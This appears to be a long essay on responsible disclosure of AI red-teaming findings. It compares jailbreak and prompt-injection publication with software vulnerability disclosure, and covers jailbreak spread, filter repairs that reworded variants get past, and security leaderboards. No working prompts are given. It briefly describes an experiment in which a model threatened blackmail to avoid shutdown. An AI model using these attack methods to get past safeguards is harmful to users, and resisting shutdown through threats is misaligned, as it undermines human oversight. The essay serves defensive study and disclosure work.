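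Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publication would damage security more often in AI than in computer security. Much of their reasoning concerned misuse that exploits social habits. In one example, criminals imitated a chief executive's voice by phone, and no patch can stop people from trusting a familiar voice. That argument is weaker for a travel assistant whose vendor can add a confirmation step. They also left out benefits unrelated to security, such as advancing science or giving the public more control over it, so a publication that slightly helps attackers could still be justified.

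### Harm added and harm avoided

Under the framework, a tester can compare the harm publication may add, if more attackers use the weakness before it is fixed, with the harm it may avoid, if the fix comes sooner. Testers rarely know the numbers, but trying hypothetical ones shows which assumptions matter.

Suppose an email assistant follows hidden instructions, and its vendor has ignored a private report. Attackers who already know the trick steal from 10 mailboxes a week. If nobody publishes anything, the vendor will repair the flaw in 18 weeks, and attackers will have stolen from 180 mailboxes by then. If the tester publishes the full method, attacks will rise to 30 mailboxes a week, but the embarrassed vendor will repair the flaw in four weeks, and the total will be 120 mailboxes.

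Publication causes 20 more thefts a week for four weeks, or 80, and prevents 10 a week for the following 14 weeks, or 140, so the tester spares a net 60 mailboxes.

If there were 2 thefts a week before publication instead of 10, and nothing else changed, silence would lead to 36 thefts and publication would still lead to 120, so the tester would have caused 84 more by publishing. Publication reduces the total only if it shortens the period of danger by a larger factor than it multiplies weekly thefts. It makes the period 4.5 times shorter in both examples, but it multiplies weekly thefts by 3 in the first and by 15 in the second.

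The table adds a warning that names the product and the danger without giving the method. All the numbers are invented.

| What the tester publishes | Weeks until repair | Total if attackers already hit 10 mailboxes a week | Total if they hit 2 a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 18 | 10 × 18 = 180 | 2 × 18 = 36 |
| A warning without the method | 6 | 12 × 6 = 72 | 4 × 6 = 24 |
| The full method | 4 | 30 × 4 = 120 | 30 × 4 = 120 |

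The warning gives the best result in both cases, but only because this vendor responds to it. If the vendor ignored the warning and still took 18 weeks, the total in the first case would be 216, worse than either silence or full disclosure. Advocates of full disclosure expect companies to behave this way.

The comparison leaves out several effects. Users who read the warning may disconnect their mailboxes, which would lower the totals for both kinds of publication. The method may work on other vendors' assistants, which would raise the total for publishing the full method. A rushed vendor may also produce a poor patch. *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* presents a formal model in which a social planner decides how long a vendor gets before disclosure, and that deadline affects both the quality and the speed of the patch.

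If a flaw can't be fixed, publishing it can't speed up a fix. Publication can then prevent harm only by leading users to protect themselves, as when artists stop relying on Glaze.

### What the software studies measured

The most widely quoted evidence that early detail helps attackers comes from Kenna Security, a company that sells software for deciding which flaws to fix first. Its *Prioritization to Prediction Volume 7* (2021) covered almost 60,000 flaws published from 2017 to 2020. For the report, a research firm called the Cyentia Institute analyzed data that Kenna had collected from nearly 500 organizations, together with attack detections from sources including the security company Fortinet. Attackers had exploited 3.7 percent of the flaws, and about a third of those exploited had public exploit code.

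When exploit code came out before the patch, exploitation happened an average of 98 days earlier (median 90) than when the patch came first. Kenna Security's *Responsible Exposure?* had reported a shift of 47 days in an earlier study of 473 exploited flaws. The later report advised readers not to make too much of the difference between the two figures, because the curves for the two groups diverge over time, so a longer study produces a larger number.

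Cyentia also tested whether publishing exploit code before a patch helped defenders. On average, organizations took 63 days to repair a flaw when the code came first and 53 days when the patch came first. Rules for detecting attacks also appeared more slowly when the code came first. Flaws with public exploit code were exploited nearly 15 times as much as those without it, across six times as many organizations.

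These large differences don't show how much of the exploitation the code caused. People may write code early for the flaws that are easiest or most profitable to exploit, which attackers would have favored anyway. Cyentia also measured exploitation from the day of the patch. Code published before that day gives attackers a head start by definition, so part of the 98-day shift comes from how Cyentia made the comparison.

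A more important limit is that Cyentia's result doesn't test whether publicity makes vendors write patches sooner, as advocates of full disclosure say it does. Cyentia measured how quickly customers installed patches, yet Kenna Security presented the result as evidence against the claim that publishing exploit code early leads to quicker patch releases.

In *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patching Behavior*, Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2006) used records from CERT/CC and SecurityFocus to estimate that disclosure made vendors 137 percent more likely to patch and that instant disclosure brought a patch forward by almost 29 days. Vendors also patched severe flaws faster and responded more slowly to flaws that CERT/CC had not handled. Arora and colleagues suggested that CERT/CC's better contacts and its analysis of the flaws might explain the difference, so a good coordinator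 may speed up patching somewhat, as publicity does.

The Shape of Code (2016), a blog that re-examined Arora's data, dated them to 2001 to 2003 and questioned the popular belief that disclosure puts pressure on vendors. Arora's 29 days and Kenna's 98 can't be combined, because Arora's figure measures when vendors released patches, while Kenna's measures how far attacks on a later set of flaws had shifted.

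Research on the attacks is mixed. *Should people who discover a software vulnerability make the information public?* (Ransbotham and Mitra, 2016) reported that full disclosure leads to attacks but they end sooner. This is the trade-off in the invented example, and which side it favors depends on the size of each effect. *Does Information Security Attack Frequency Increase with Vulnerability Disclosure?* found that patched flaws attracted more attacks on average than secret flaws or published ones without a patch. One likely reason is that attackers can learn from a patch where the flaw was before many customers have installed it.

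*How a Private Dust-Up Over Publicizing Exploits Became Very Public* (Bellis, 2021) describes a free tool that the security firm BitDefender released in 2021 to unlock files encrypted by the DarkSide ransomware group. A day later, the group announced that it had fixed the flaw the tool relied on. Two other researchers had been quietly using the same flaw to help victims.

Bellis, a co-founder of Kenna, presented this as a warning against publicity and suggested that silence might have reduced the damage when DarkSide attacked the Colonial Pipeline company that May. Nobody knows whether the flaw would have stayed secret for those four months. The case also supports advocates of publicity in one respect, since the people responsible for the faulty software repaired it within a day of the publicity, although in this case those people were the criminals.

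### React2Shell, December 2025

A more recent case shows what each additional level of detail can do. On December 3, 2025, Meta disclosed a flaw in React, a popular library for building web applications. The flaw, later called React2Shell, let an attacker run commands on a vulnerable server without logging in. Corrected versions were available, but each website's owner had to install them.

Cloudflare's *React2Shell and related RSC vulnerabilities threat brief* reported scanning and attempted attacks within hours. Paganini (2025), in *AWS*, reported that Amazon's cloud business also saw several China-linked groups exploiting the flaw within hours. Apparently, no working exploit code was public at that point. eSecurity Planet's *Google Finds Server Takeovers Linked to React2Shell Exploitation* noted that some early published code was incomplete or did not work.

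That changed the next day, December 4, when the security company Rapid7 confirmed at 4:30 p.m. Eastern time that a researcher had published a working exploit, according to its *React2Shell (CVE-2025-55182)* (2025). On December 5 Lachlan Davidson, who had found the flaw, published his own exploit, and a ready-made version became available for Metasploit, a toolkit that both testers and attackers use. By December 8, Rapid7's decoy servers were recording attacks that used the technique published on December 4. The attackers had changed only the harmless part of the code, replacing it with their own commands.

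*Multiple Threat Actors Rapidly Exploit React2Shell* (2026), by Japan's computer emergency response center (JPCERT/CC), traces the attacks on one server. Somebody installed a cryptocurrency miner on it at 3:52 p.m. Japanese time on December 5, about nine hours after Rapid7 had confirmed the public exploit. Other attackers added backdoors over the next two days, and suspicious requests came from more than 100 addresses. The owners learned of the break-in only when a user reported that somebody had defaced their website with a warning, in four languages, to install the patch.

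This evidence gives both sides some support. The most capable attackers began as soon as the advisory and the patch were public, so withholding the exploit code would not have kept them away. But the later attacks on Rapid7's decoys copied a published technique, which suggests that the code brought in people who had been waiting for it. The Goldilocks zone had widened within two days. Nobody can say how long these attackers would have needed without the code, but it may have been only a few days, since so many people were studying the patch.

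React2Shell was also an extreme case. Tenable's *Cyber risk lurks in the vulnerability disclosure gaps* found public demonstration code for only 2.6 percent of the 63,862 flaws catalogued between January 2024 and September 2025. More than half of that code appeared within a week, but published code is rare enough that a tester shouldn't assume somebody else is about to release it.

### Where chatbots differ from software

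The owners of thousands of websites each had to repair React2Shell, but a company can repair a hosted chatbot for everyone at once, if it can find a change that works. This removes the delay from customers who are slow to install patches, which caused much of the harm that Kenna measured. Central repair therefore strengthens the case for keeping a method private until the repair is in place, because publishing it afterwards exposes fewer people, but it also gives the company less excuse for delay.

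A central repair also gives attackers less to study. They can't read a developer's new classifier the way they can compare the old and new versions of React line by line, so they have to send it prompts and see what gets through. That takes time and may lead the developer to close their accounts.

But a central repair covers only one company's models, and jailbreaks often transfer to others. In *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested prompts designed for ChatGPT on several models, using questions that OpenAI's policy prohibited. The most effective prompts got answers from Google's PaLM 2 in 91 percent of attempts and from Vicuna, an open model, in 95 percent. Without any jailbreak, PaLM 2 already answered 53 percent of the questions and Vicuna 48 percent, so the prompts' effect was smaller than the first figures suggest, though still large.

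Dolly, an open model, answered 86 percent of the questions without a jailbreak and 94 percent with the most effective one. Publishing a jailbreak for a model with almost no safeguards helps attackers very little, and developers cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded.

Van hamme and Anthropic both argued that a jailbreak's answers are already public. That may well be true of most jailbreaks, but the study by Shen and colleagues can't confirm it. They counted an attempt as successful if the model answered the question, and did not measure whether an attacker could have found the same answer elsewhere.

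If the argument is correct in a particular case, publishing the method adds almost no harm, but a faster repair also prevents almost none. The tester then needs another reason to publish, such as showing that a company's claims about its safeguards are false.

### How jailbreak prompts spread

Shen and colleagues provide the most detailed measurements of how jailbreaks circulated in the first year after ChatGPT's release. They gathered 15,140 prompts shared between December 2022 and December 2023 on Reddit, Discord and prompt-sharing websites, and in two open datasets. They classified 1,405 as jailbreaks, relying mostly on labels from the people who shared them. Three reviewers checked a sample of 400 prompts and agreed almost completely.

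Of the 803 accounts that shared a jailbreak, 632 did so only once, but 28 kept refining and sharing jailbreaks for more than 100 days. The most active account posted 36 over 250 days and adapted its methods from GPT-3.5 to newer models, including GPT-4 and Google's Bard.

Shen and colleagues grouped prompts with similar wording into 131 families to see how prompts spread. More than 90 percent of the families contained fewer than nine prompts. On average, these small families came from two accounts, reached two sources and lasted 42 days. The 11 larger families averaged 24 accounts, seven sources and 208 days. They suggested that people pass on prompts that work and that unsuccessful ones soon disappear.

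Jailbreaks generally started on Reddit or Discord and reached the prompt-sharing websites an average of 23 days later. From September 2023, those websites supplied about three quarters of the new jailbreaks. In less than a year, the community had turned published methods into ready-to-use tools. Some users had begun to package a jailbreak with a model and offer it as a service, so visitors could use the jailbreak without knowing what it contained.

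This is good evidence that people copy and adapt published jailbreaks, but much weaker evidence about harm, because the researchers counted shared prompts, not what people did with them. Many users may have wanted rude jokes or sexual stories. The data also end in December 2023, before companies gave chatbots much access to mailboxes and payments, and before developers introduced classifiers like those that protect Fable 5.

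A developer could answer the question about harm far better than outsiders can, because it could search its logs for uses of a jailbreak before and after the method was published. It could then report how many accounts used the method, how soon after publication, and for what kinds of requests. The number of accounts already using it before publication would be especially useful, because it would replace the least certain number in the invented example.

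### Whether attackers already know

Testers often say that they are telling attackers nothing new. Kenna's earlier data allow a rough check of this claim for software. InfoQ's *The Attacker Defender Divide* (2021) reported that attackers had exploited about a quarter of the vulnerabilities before disclosure. This must mean a quarter of the vulnerabilities that were ever exploited, since attackers ignore most flaws. The true share may be higher because secret attacks are hard to detect, but the claim still seems to have been wrong more often than right.

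For chatbots, how much detail to publish depends on the method. A jailbreak from one of the 11 large families had been on several platforms for months, so a newspaper that described it in 2023 would have told determined attackers very little that was new. Most of the smaller families had reached only a couple of places, and republishing one of those jailbreaks could have exposed it to people who would never otherwise have seen it.

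How much detail to publish also depends on which attackers the tester has in mind. Shevlane and Dafoe warn against considering only the most capable, such as a state that employs its own researchers, because many others have fewer resources. People on jailbreaking forums already knew the kind of trick in Chris White's screenshot, but the people who copied it apparently either didn't know it or hadn't thought to try it.

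Another claim is that attackers keep their best methods to themselves, and Shen and colleagues found one clear example. A family of prompts that started on Discord took 109 days to reach the websites and 142 to reach Reddit. Commenters on Discord had asked members not to post the prompts in public, to avoid detection. They evidently believed that publicity would lead developers to block the prompts.

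One family of prompts isn't enough to establish a general habit, and nothing shows that these prompts were better than the others. The study also can't measure how often attackers keep a method secret, because methods that nobody shares never enter the data. The claim is therefore plausible but largely untested, and anyone who asserts it confidently should explain how they know about methods attackers have hidden.

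The two claims also conflict. If skilled attackers hide their best methods, most other attackers don't know them, and publishing a method would give it to everyone. Secrecy among attackers is a strong reason to tell developers about a method, since they may not find it on Reddit, but a much weaker reason to tell the public.

### When to publish the full method

The best argument for full disclosure is that it lets readers check the claim. If Mindgard had printed the exact prompt it used on Grok, many people could have run it and counted how often it worked. A company can also dismiss a vague warning more easily than a test that any customer can repeat.

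Defenders sometimes need real attacks too. Richard Socher, then chief scientist at the software company Salesforce, made this argument in 2019 to defend publishing a text generator. Shen and colleagues reasoned similarly when they committed to sharing their collection of jailbreaks. By the time they submitted the paper, they had notified five organizations, including OpenAI, and only LMSYS had acknowledged the report. Researchers can test defenses on such a collection. Most of it came from places anyone could visit, but it saves attackers from having to search for jailbreaks, and part of it came from invitation-only Discord servers.

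Critics reply that testers can give most of these benefits to a smaller group. A tester can let an independent expert or a journalist watch the attack, as Mindgard did with the BBC, and publish that person's account. Researchers can request the full text. A University of Washington team built Grover, a model that generates fake news, to help people learn to detect it. The team at first shared the largest version only by email, then released it publicly several months later. Private sharing favors people with credentials, and the tester has to decide whom to trust. But testers who start privately can widen access later, which is safer than publishing a prompt that they can't withdraw once thousands of people have copied it.

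Critics of publishing the full method have the better argument when the weakness still works and the people at risk can't protect themselves. A public warning with redacted evidence usually creates most of the pressure on companies to fix the weakness, and releasing the rest mainly increases the number of attackers. Advocates are more persuasive once the affected companies have fixed the weakness, or when the worst result is embarrassment, because withholding the method then protects almost nobody and makes the claim harder to check.

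The hardest case is a company that ignores both private reports and public warnings while attackers are already stealing from its users. Publishing the full method can then do less harm than withholding it, but the tester needs evidence that the attacks are happening and a reason to expect that publishing the method will make the company act when warnings did not. Meeting both conditions would still not justify publishing a jailbreak for weapons, because a single attacker who succeeds could do more harm than years of faster repairs would prevent.

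Kenna's report recommended a further delay for software, praising Project Zero for giving organizations an extra 30 days to install patches before it published the full details. This delay is unnecessary for a single chatbot once its company has fixed the flaw, but the makers of similar products still need it because the method may work on theirs.

The travel assistant tester's March 16 article should name the vendor, explain that the assistant obeyed hidden instructions, and show the invented trip details arriving at an outside address. It should leave out the exact email, since hidden instructions can still influence the assistant and other vendors may not have added a confirmation step. The tester can send those vendors the email's text privately, with a publication date, and add it to the article once they have had time to test their products.

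## Testing what the demonstration changed

A few weeks after publishing, a tester can check whether the demonstration did any good. By then the company has often announced that the trick no longer works. That may be true of the published message while a reworded one still works, so the tester has to check separately whether the chatbot has become less vulnerable to that kind of manipulation. The demonstration may also have changed the company's policies or the public's understanding of the risk, even if the chatbot is as vulnerable as before.

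Policy changes are the easiest to check because companies usually publish and date them. Google extended its spam policy to AI answers in the months after Germain's hoax, and Anthropic opened a program for reports of cyber jailbreaks after the Fable 5 suspension. Neither step proves that a product became harder to manipulate. FAR.AI's *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research* reports that the organization's tests led OpenAI and Google to make fixes in GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, but that many of the problems it finds still have no technical solution.

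Testers should also be careful about claiming that their demonstration caused a fix. Developers update their models often, and an update can break an old trick by accident. Testers can compare the result with a similar chatbot that they tested but did not name in the article. If the trick stopped working on both in the same week, a shared model update is a more likely explanation than bad publicity.

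### Why repairs stop at the published example

A demonstration gives the company one example to fix, and customers and reporters will try the same example afterwards. Blocking it takes far less work than removing the underlying weakness, so a company under pressure blocks the example first and has little reason to do more once people stop asking about it.

FAR.AI's researchers took this into account when they collected jailbreaks for a public leaderboard, mostly adapting public jailbreaks instead of copying them (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026, *AI Security Leaderboard*). They assumed that exact copies would work less well because companies patch widely shared jailbreaks, but that the underlying mechanism would still work in new wording. This fits Mindgard's experience with ChatGPT, where small changes of wording got around the block.

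Blocking the exact text stops people who only copy and paste it, but does little against someone willing to spend ten minutes rewording it.

### Retesting a shop's chatbot

Suppose a tester has shown that an online shop's chatbot will promise discounts the shop does not offer, and the vendor says it has fixed the problem. The tester first sends the original message in 100 new conversations, then tries variants the vendor has never seen. These variants use the same trick but change the wording, the language or the number of messages.

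The tester also asks ordinary questions about discounts, because a filter that blocks every message containing the word "discount" would stop the trick but also annoy the shop's customers. The tester repeats the whole test after later model updates. The numbers in the table are invented.

| What the tester sends | Before the repair | One week after | After a model update three months later |
|---|---|---|---|
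| The original message, 100 times | 70 false discounts | 1 false discount | 18 false discounts |
| Ten unseen variants, 10 times each | 64 false discounts | 45 false discounts | 50 false discounts |
| 100 ordinary questions about discounts | 2 refusals | 14 refusals | 3 refusals |

A week after the repair, the chatbot blocks the original message 99 times in 100, so the vendor's announcement is true. But the repair cut the variants' success rate by less than a third, and they still work 45 times in 100. If each variant works at that rate, a customer who tries three of them has an 83 percent chance of getting a false discount. The repair also made the product worse for ordinary customers, because the chatbot now turns away 14 honest questions in 100.

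After the model update, the refusals almost disappear, but the original message works again in 18 attempts. The vendor may have loosened its filter after complaints, or the new model may respond differently to the message. An outsider cannot tell which of these happened, but can report that the repair has partly failed.

Ten variants tried ten times each are weaker evidence than they look. The 45 successes could come from five variants that nearly always work or from ten that work about half the time, so the tester should publish the count for each variant. The original message succeeded only once, but its true success rate could be as high as about 5 percent.

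The tester should write and try variants of the attack before sending the first report, because a variant that fails after the repair proves nothing if it also failed before. The tester then faces an awkward choice about which variants to give the vendor. If the vendor receives all of them, it can block each one individually, and the retest will not show whether it fixed anything else.

A tester can reasonably withhold a few variants from the vendor when the worst result is a false discount. If the attack could empty mailboxes or help somebody build a weapon, the tester should report everything that works and write new variants for the retest. The new variants will have no earlier success rate for comparison, but warning the vendor fully matters much more.

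Some of the variants should be longer conversations. In Cisco's *Proprietary Problems*, spreading an attack over several messages raised the success rate from 2.74 to 24.68 percent against GPT-5.4, and from 18.10 to 73.35 percent against Gemini 3 Pro. It lowered the rate against Amazon's Nova Lite by almost 35 percentage points, so a tester cannot predict multi-message results from single-message results. Cisco sells security products and benefits when models look weak, but it reported a decrease as well as increases.

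A model's settings also affect how often attacks succeed. When Cisco switched on Grok 4.1 Fast's reasoning mode, the success rate of Cisco's longer attacks dropped by almost 45 points. A tester who changes the settings between tests may therefore mistake the effect of the new settings for a repair.

### Repair from a few examples

Developers can do more than block a single message. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested whether a developer could block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing only a few examples. Some of the researchers worked at Anthropic, which had an interest in the answer. They argued that developers should not count on a perfect defense, because people had publicly broken even very good ones within hours of release. They also recommended that developers watch for new jailbreaks and respond quickly.

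The method starts with one successful jailbreak. A language model summarizes how the jailbreak works and writes imitations of it for other harmful requests. The developer trains a filter that checks users' messages, using these imitations and harmless messages as training data, then adjusts the filter's threshold to keep refusals at about their earlier rate.

Peng and colleagues tried this on GPT-4o and two smaller open models with six kinds of jailbreak. For each kind, they held back a variant from the filter's training, such as a request written in a different code. After retraining on one example of each kind, the filter cut the success rate by 99.6 percent for the kinds used in training and by 93.6 percent for the held-back variants.

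Much of the filter's success came from the imitations. When the researchers trained it on the original examples alone, about 12 percent of attacks still succeeded, compared with about 1.3 percent when they generated 1,000 imitations for each kind of attack. Refusals of harmless messages rose only slightly. But the researchers took the harmless messages for training from the same collection as those they used to measure refusals, so refusals would probably rise more in a real product.

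Peng and colleagues also tested a simpler repair, in which a language model wrote text patterns for the system to block. Given one example of each kind of attack, the model wrote patterns that cut the success rate of familiar attacks more than fifteenfold but worked noticeably less well against the unseen variants. A company that relies on such patterns could easily get results like the shop's.

The experiment's main weakness is that the researchers fixed the unseen variants in advance, whereas a real attacker can probe the repaired filter and design around it. Peng and colleagues acknowledged this and warned that rapid repair may not be enough on its own when a single harmful answer can cause substantial damage. Instructions for a weapon, for example, can't be taken back once a chatbot has given them, whereas a shop can absorb a few false discounts while its vendor retrains a filter.

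Two years later, Timm and colleagues similarly recommended that developers turn each jailbreak that testers discover into a reusable template and include it in later tests. They attributed the strongest safeguards they saw to more than a year of work on layered defenses, which Anthropic had deployed by May 2025 and OpenAI by July 2025. Rapid repair is therefore probably most useful when added to layered defenses. Testers can also fairly ask any developer that has blocked only the published example whether it tried generating variants and training on them.

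### FAR.AI's leaderboard

An organization can keep retesting a product for years, which a single tester will seldom do. FAR.AI launched its AI Security Leaderboard in July 2026 to compare leading models under the same conditions and update the comparison as new models appear.

Timm and colleagues collected 67 jailbreak techniques, most of them from published research, code repositories and online communities. Some techniques carry the harmful request, and others disguise it, add to it or follow it up. They combined the techniques into 1,500 attacks. Software chose 1,000 of these at random, and one experienced tester chose the other 500.

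The attacks were tested on 360 harmful goals, 72 for each of five subjects: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats. Running every attack on every goal would have cost too much, so each attack was first tried on eight goals per subject. An attack that succeeded on at least half of them was tried on 24 more, and those that passed this second round were tried on all 72. FAR.AI applied its 75 percent threshold for a universal jailbreak to the full 72.

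| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert attacks | Average spent per jailbreak found | Estimated cost to an attacker who needs one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 | $102 to $206, depending on the subject; over $14,200 in biology |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 | $307 to $581, depending on the subject; over $14,200 in biology |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | None found | Over $14,200 |
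| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | None found | Over $14,200 |

Against Grok 4.5, 77 percent of the expert's attacks were universal in at least one subject, compared with about 6 percent of the random ones. A company that tests its fix only with random variations may therefore badly underestimate what a skilled attacker can do.

FAR.AI calculated the averages in one cost column by dividing what it spent on random attacks by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. The other column estimates the cost for an attacker who needs only one jailbreak but has to make sure it is reliable, and it allows for jailbreaks that are nearly the same. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), highlighted a cost of $24 for cyber jailbreaks of Grok 4.5, which is an average. The corresponding estimate for an attacker who needs one is $206.

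The announcement also claimed that $58 was enough to develop an attack on Grok 4.5 that worked "across every domain we tested". This claim is broader than the technical results, in which FAR.AI found no universal biology jailbreak for that model. All the figures assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's toolkit.

FAR.AI found no successful attack, so its figure of $14,200 is a statistical minimum. An attacker using the same approach would probably have to spend at least that much and might never succeed. The figure does not cover other methods, such as attacks that adapt to a model's replies, which FAR.AI left out. Those attacks can be especially effective against the strongest models but cost much more to run.

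Software scored the answers, and the researchers compared its scores with human judgments of 600 answers. The software wrongly counted 2.3 percent of failed attacks as successes, but it missed 23.6 percent of real successes, and a third of those in biology. If it missed a third of every attack's successes, even a perfect biology jailbreak would score about 67 percent, below the 75 percent threshold. The software evidently missed fewer successes for some attacks, since the same method found ten universal biology jailbreaks for the older Grok 4.3, but the zeros in biology still warrant caution.

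The counts for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol have some outside support. In August, *Capability is closing the open closed gap security is not* (2026), by the security company F5, reported that Fable 5 had entered F5's separate monthly leaderboard at the top for security and Grok 4.5 at the bottom. Neither ranking shows whether the jailbroken answers would have helped an attacker, since Timm and colleagues did not check them for accuracy or measure capability gain.

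FAR.AI withheld some details of the successful jailbreaks and shortened its sample transcripts. It sent the full report to leading AI companies before publication and offers it on request to government bodies, AI safety institutes, developers and established security researchers. This is a sensible compromise for attacks that may still work on dangerous subjects, although other readers cannot repeat the tests and must trust FAR.AI's counts.

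### Gray Swan's tracker

Gray Swan launched its Frontier Hazard Tracker on December 1, 2026. The tracker covers more kinds of failure than FAR.AI's leaderboard, including indirect prompt injection and AI agents that cheat on their tasks. It had 17 benchmarks and 78 model reports in early December. Gray Swan keeps the test questions private to keep them out of training data, which makes it harder for a developer to improve its score by fixing only those questions.

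The company also collects new attacks through public competitions. In one held from November 16 to 27, 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts and got past a model's safeguards in 2.8 percent of them. About a quarter of the participants succeeded at least once. The success rate per attempt ranged from 0.3 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4 percent for NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.

Gray Swan (2026) said that it pays for its public evaluations itself, has full editorial control over the findings and follows a published conflict-of-interest policy. It needs such a policy because it also sells private tests to developers. Its sales page, *The Evaluation Frontier Labs Trust Before They Ship*, offers them findings "rigorous enough to cite in your model card", the document a developer publishes about a new model.

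Gray Swan also developed 12 of the 17 benchmarks with NVIDIA, which makes its own models. An NVIDIA model had the worst result in the November competition, which is mildly reassuring, but the competition is separate from the benchmarks.

Evaluators who depend on a developer for access may have to accept its conditions on what they publish. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reported in October 2026 that some contracts can bar evaluators from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent. Anthropic told Reuters that evaluators it had already worked with decide what to publish, but that it reserved the right to approve reports from new ones. Evaluators who test from outside are freer to publish but learn less about how the safeguards work.

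### What each kind of test misses

Regular measurement can show whether a class of weakness is shrinking, which a single demonstration cannot. When FAR.AI compared Grok 4.3 with Grok 4.5, the number of universal biology jailbreaks among the expert's attacks fell from ten to zero, but the numbers for the other four subjects stayed similar or rose. Someone who had demonstrated only a biology jailbreak might have concluded that the new version was safer overall.

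But readers can learn little about a particular shop's chatbot from a leaderboard. FAR.AI sent its attacks directly to the models, without a shop's instructions, customer records or connected software. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI risks, said in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very hard to make test results informative outside the test's settings. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, added that evaluations become less accurate as systems become more complex. A demonstration on the shop's own website avoids this problem, though only for one product at one time.

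Standing tests can also go out of date. Once FAR.AI has given developers its full report, they can block the exact attacks in it, so FAR.AI will need new variants to learn whether the next models resist the whole class of attacks. FAR.AI plans to revise its standard as attacks and defenses change.

The two approaches work well together. A tester who finds a new class of weakness in a live product can share it privately with an organization that runs regular tests. That organization can then check many models for it long after the tester has moved on.

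### Whether people became more careful

The effect on the public is the hardest to measure, and testers often settle for counting headlines. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* shows why that is a poor substitute. In May 2025, Anthropic published an experiment in which its model Claude Opus 4 threatened to expose a fictional user's affair to avoid being shut down. The story reached the news and Congress, but most of the coverage did not emphasize that the researchers had repeatedly tried to make the model commit blackmail. Aengus Lynch, who led the study, told Transformer that he wanted to educate people about the risks, but many readers may instead have learned that chatbots blackmail people on their own initiative.

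That was a developer's own experiment rather than an outsider's demonstration, and Transformer described the coverage but not its effect on readers. The survey by Li and colleagues asked members of the public about AI risks but did not compare people before and after they saw a demonstration. Neither source shows whether people who hear about a failure use chatbots more carefully or simply trust them less.

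A researcher could test what a demonstration changed by randomly assigning some people to read about it and others to read something unrelated. Both groups would then judge a mix of correct and false chatbot answers. These invented results show the difference between care and general distrust.

| Group | Correct answers accepted | False answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Read something unrelated | 80 of 100 | 60 of 100 |
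| Read about the demonstration and became more careful | 76 of 100 | 30 of 100 |
| Read about the demonstration and only became less trusting | 50 of 100 | 30 of 100 |

Both groups that read about the demonstration accept half as many false answers as the group that did not. But the less trusting people also reject many more correct answers, so they are no better at telling correct answers from false ones. If the researcher asked only whether people trusted chatbots less, this reaction could easily look like a success. The researcher should test everyone again a month later, because a vivid story may change people's behavior for only a few days.

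When a demonstration warns about a specific product, companies already have better evidence of how customers respond than any survey. For example, the makers of email assistants could report how many customers disconnected their mailboxes in the week after a demonstration, and how many of those had reconnected them a month later.
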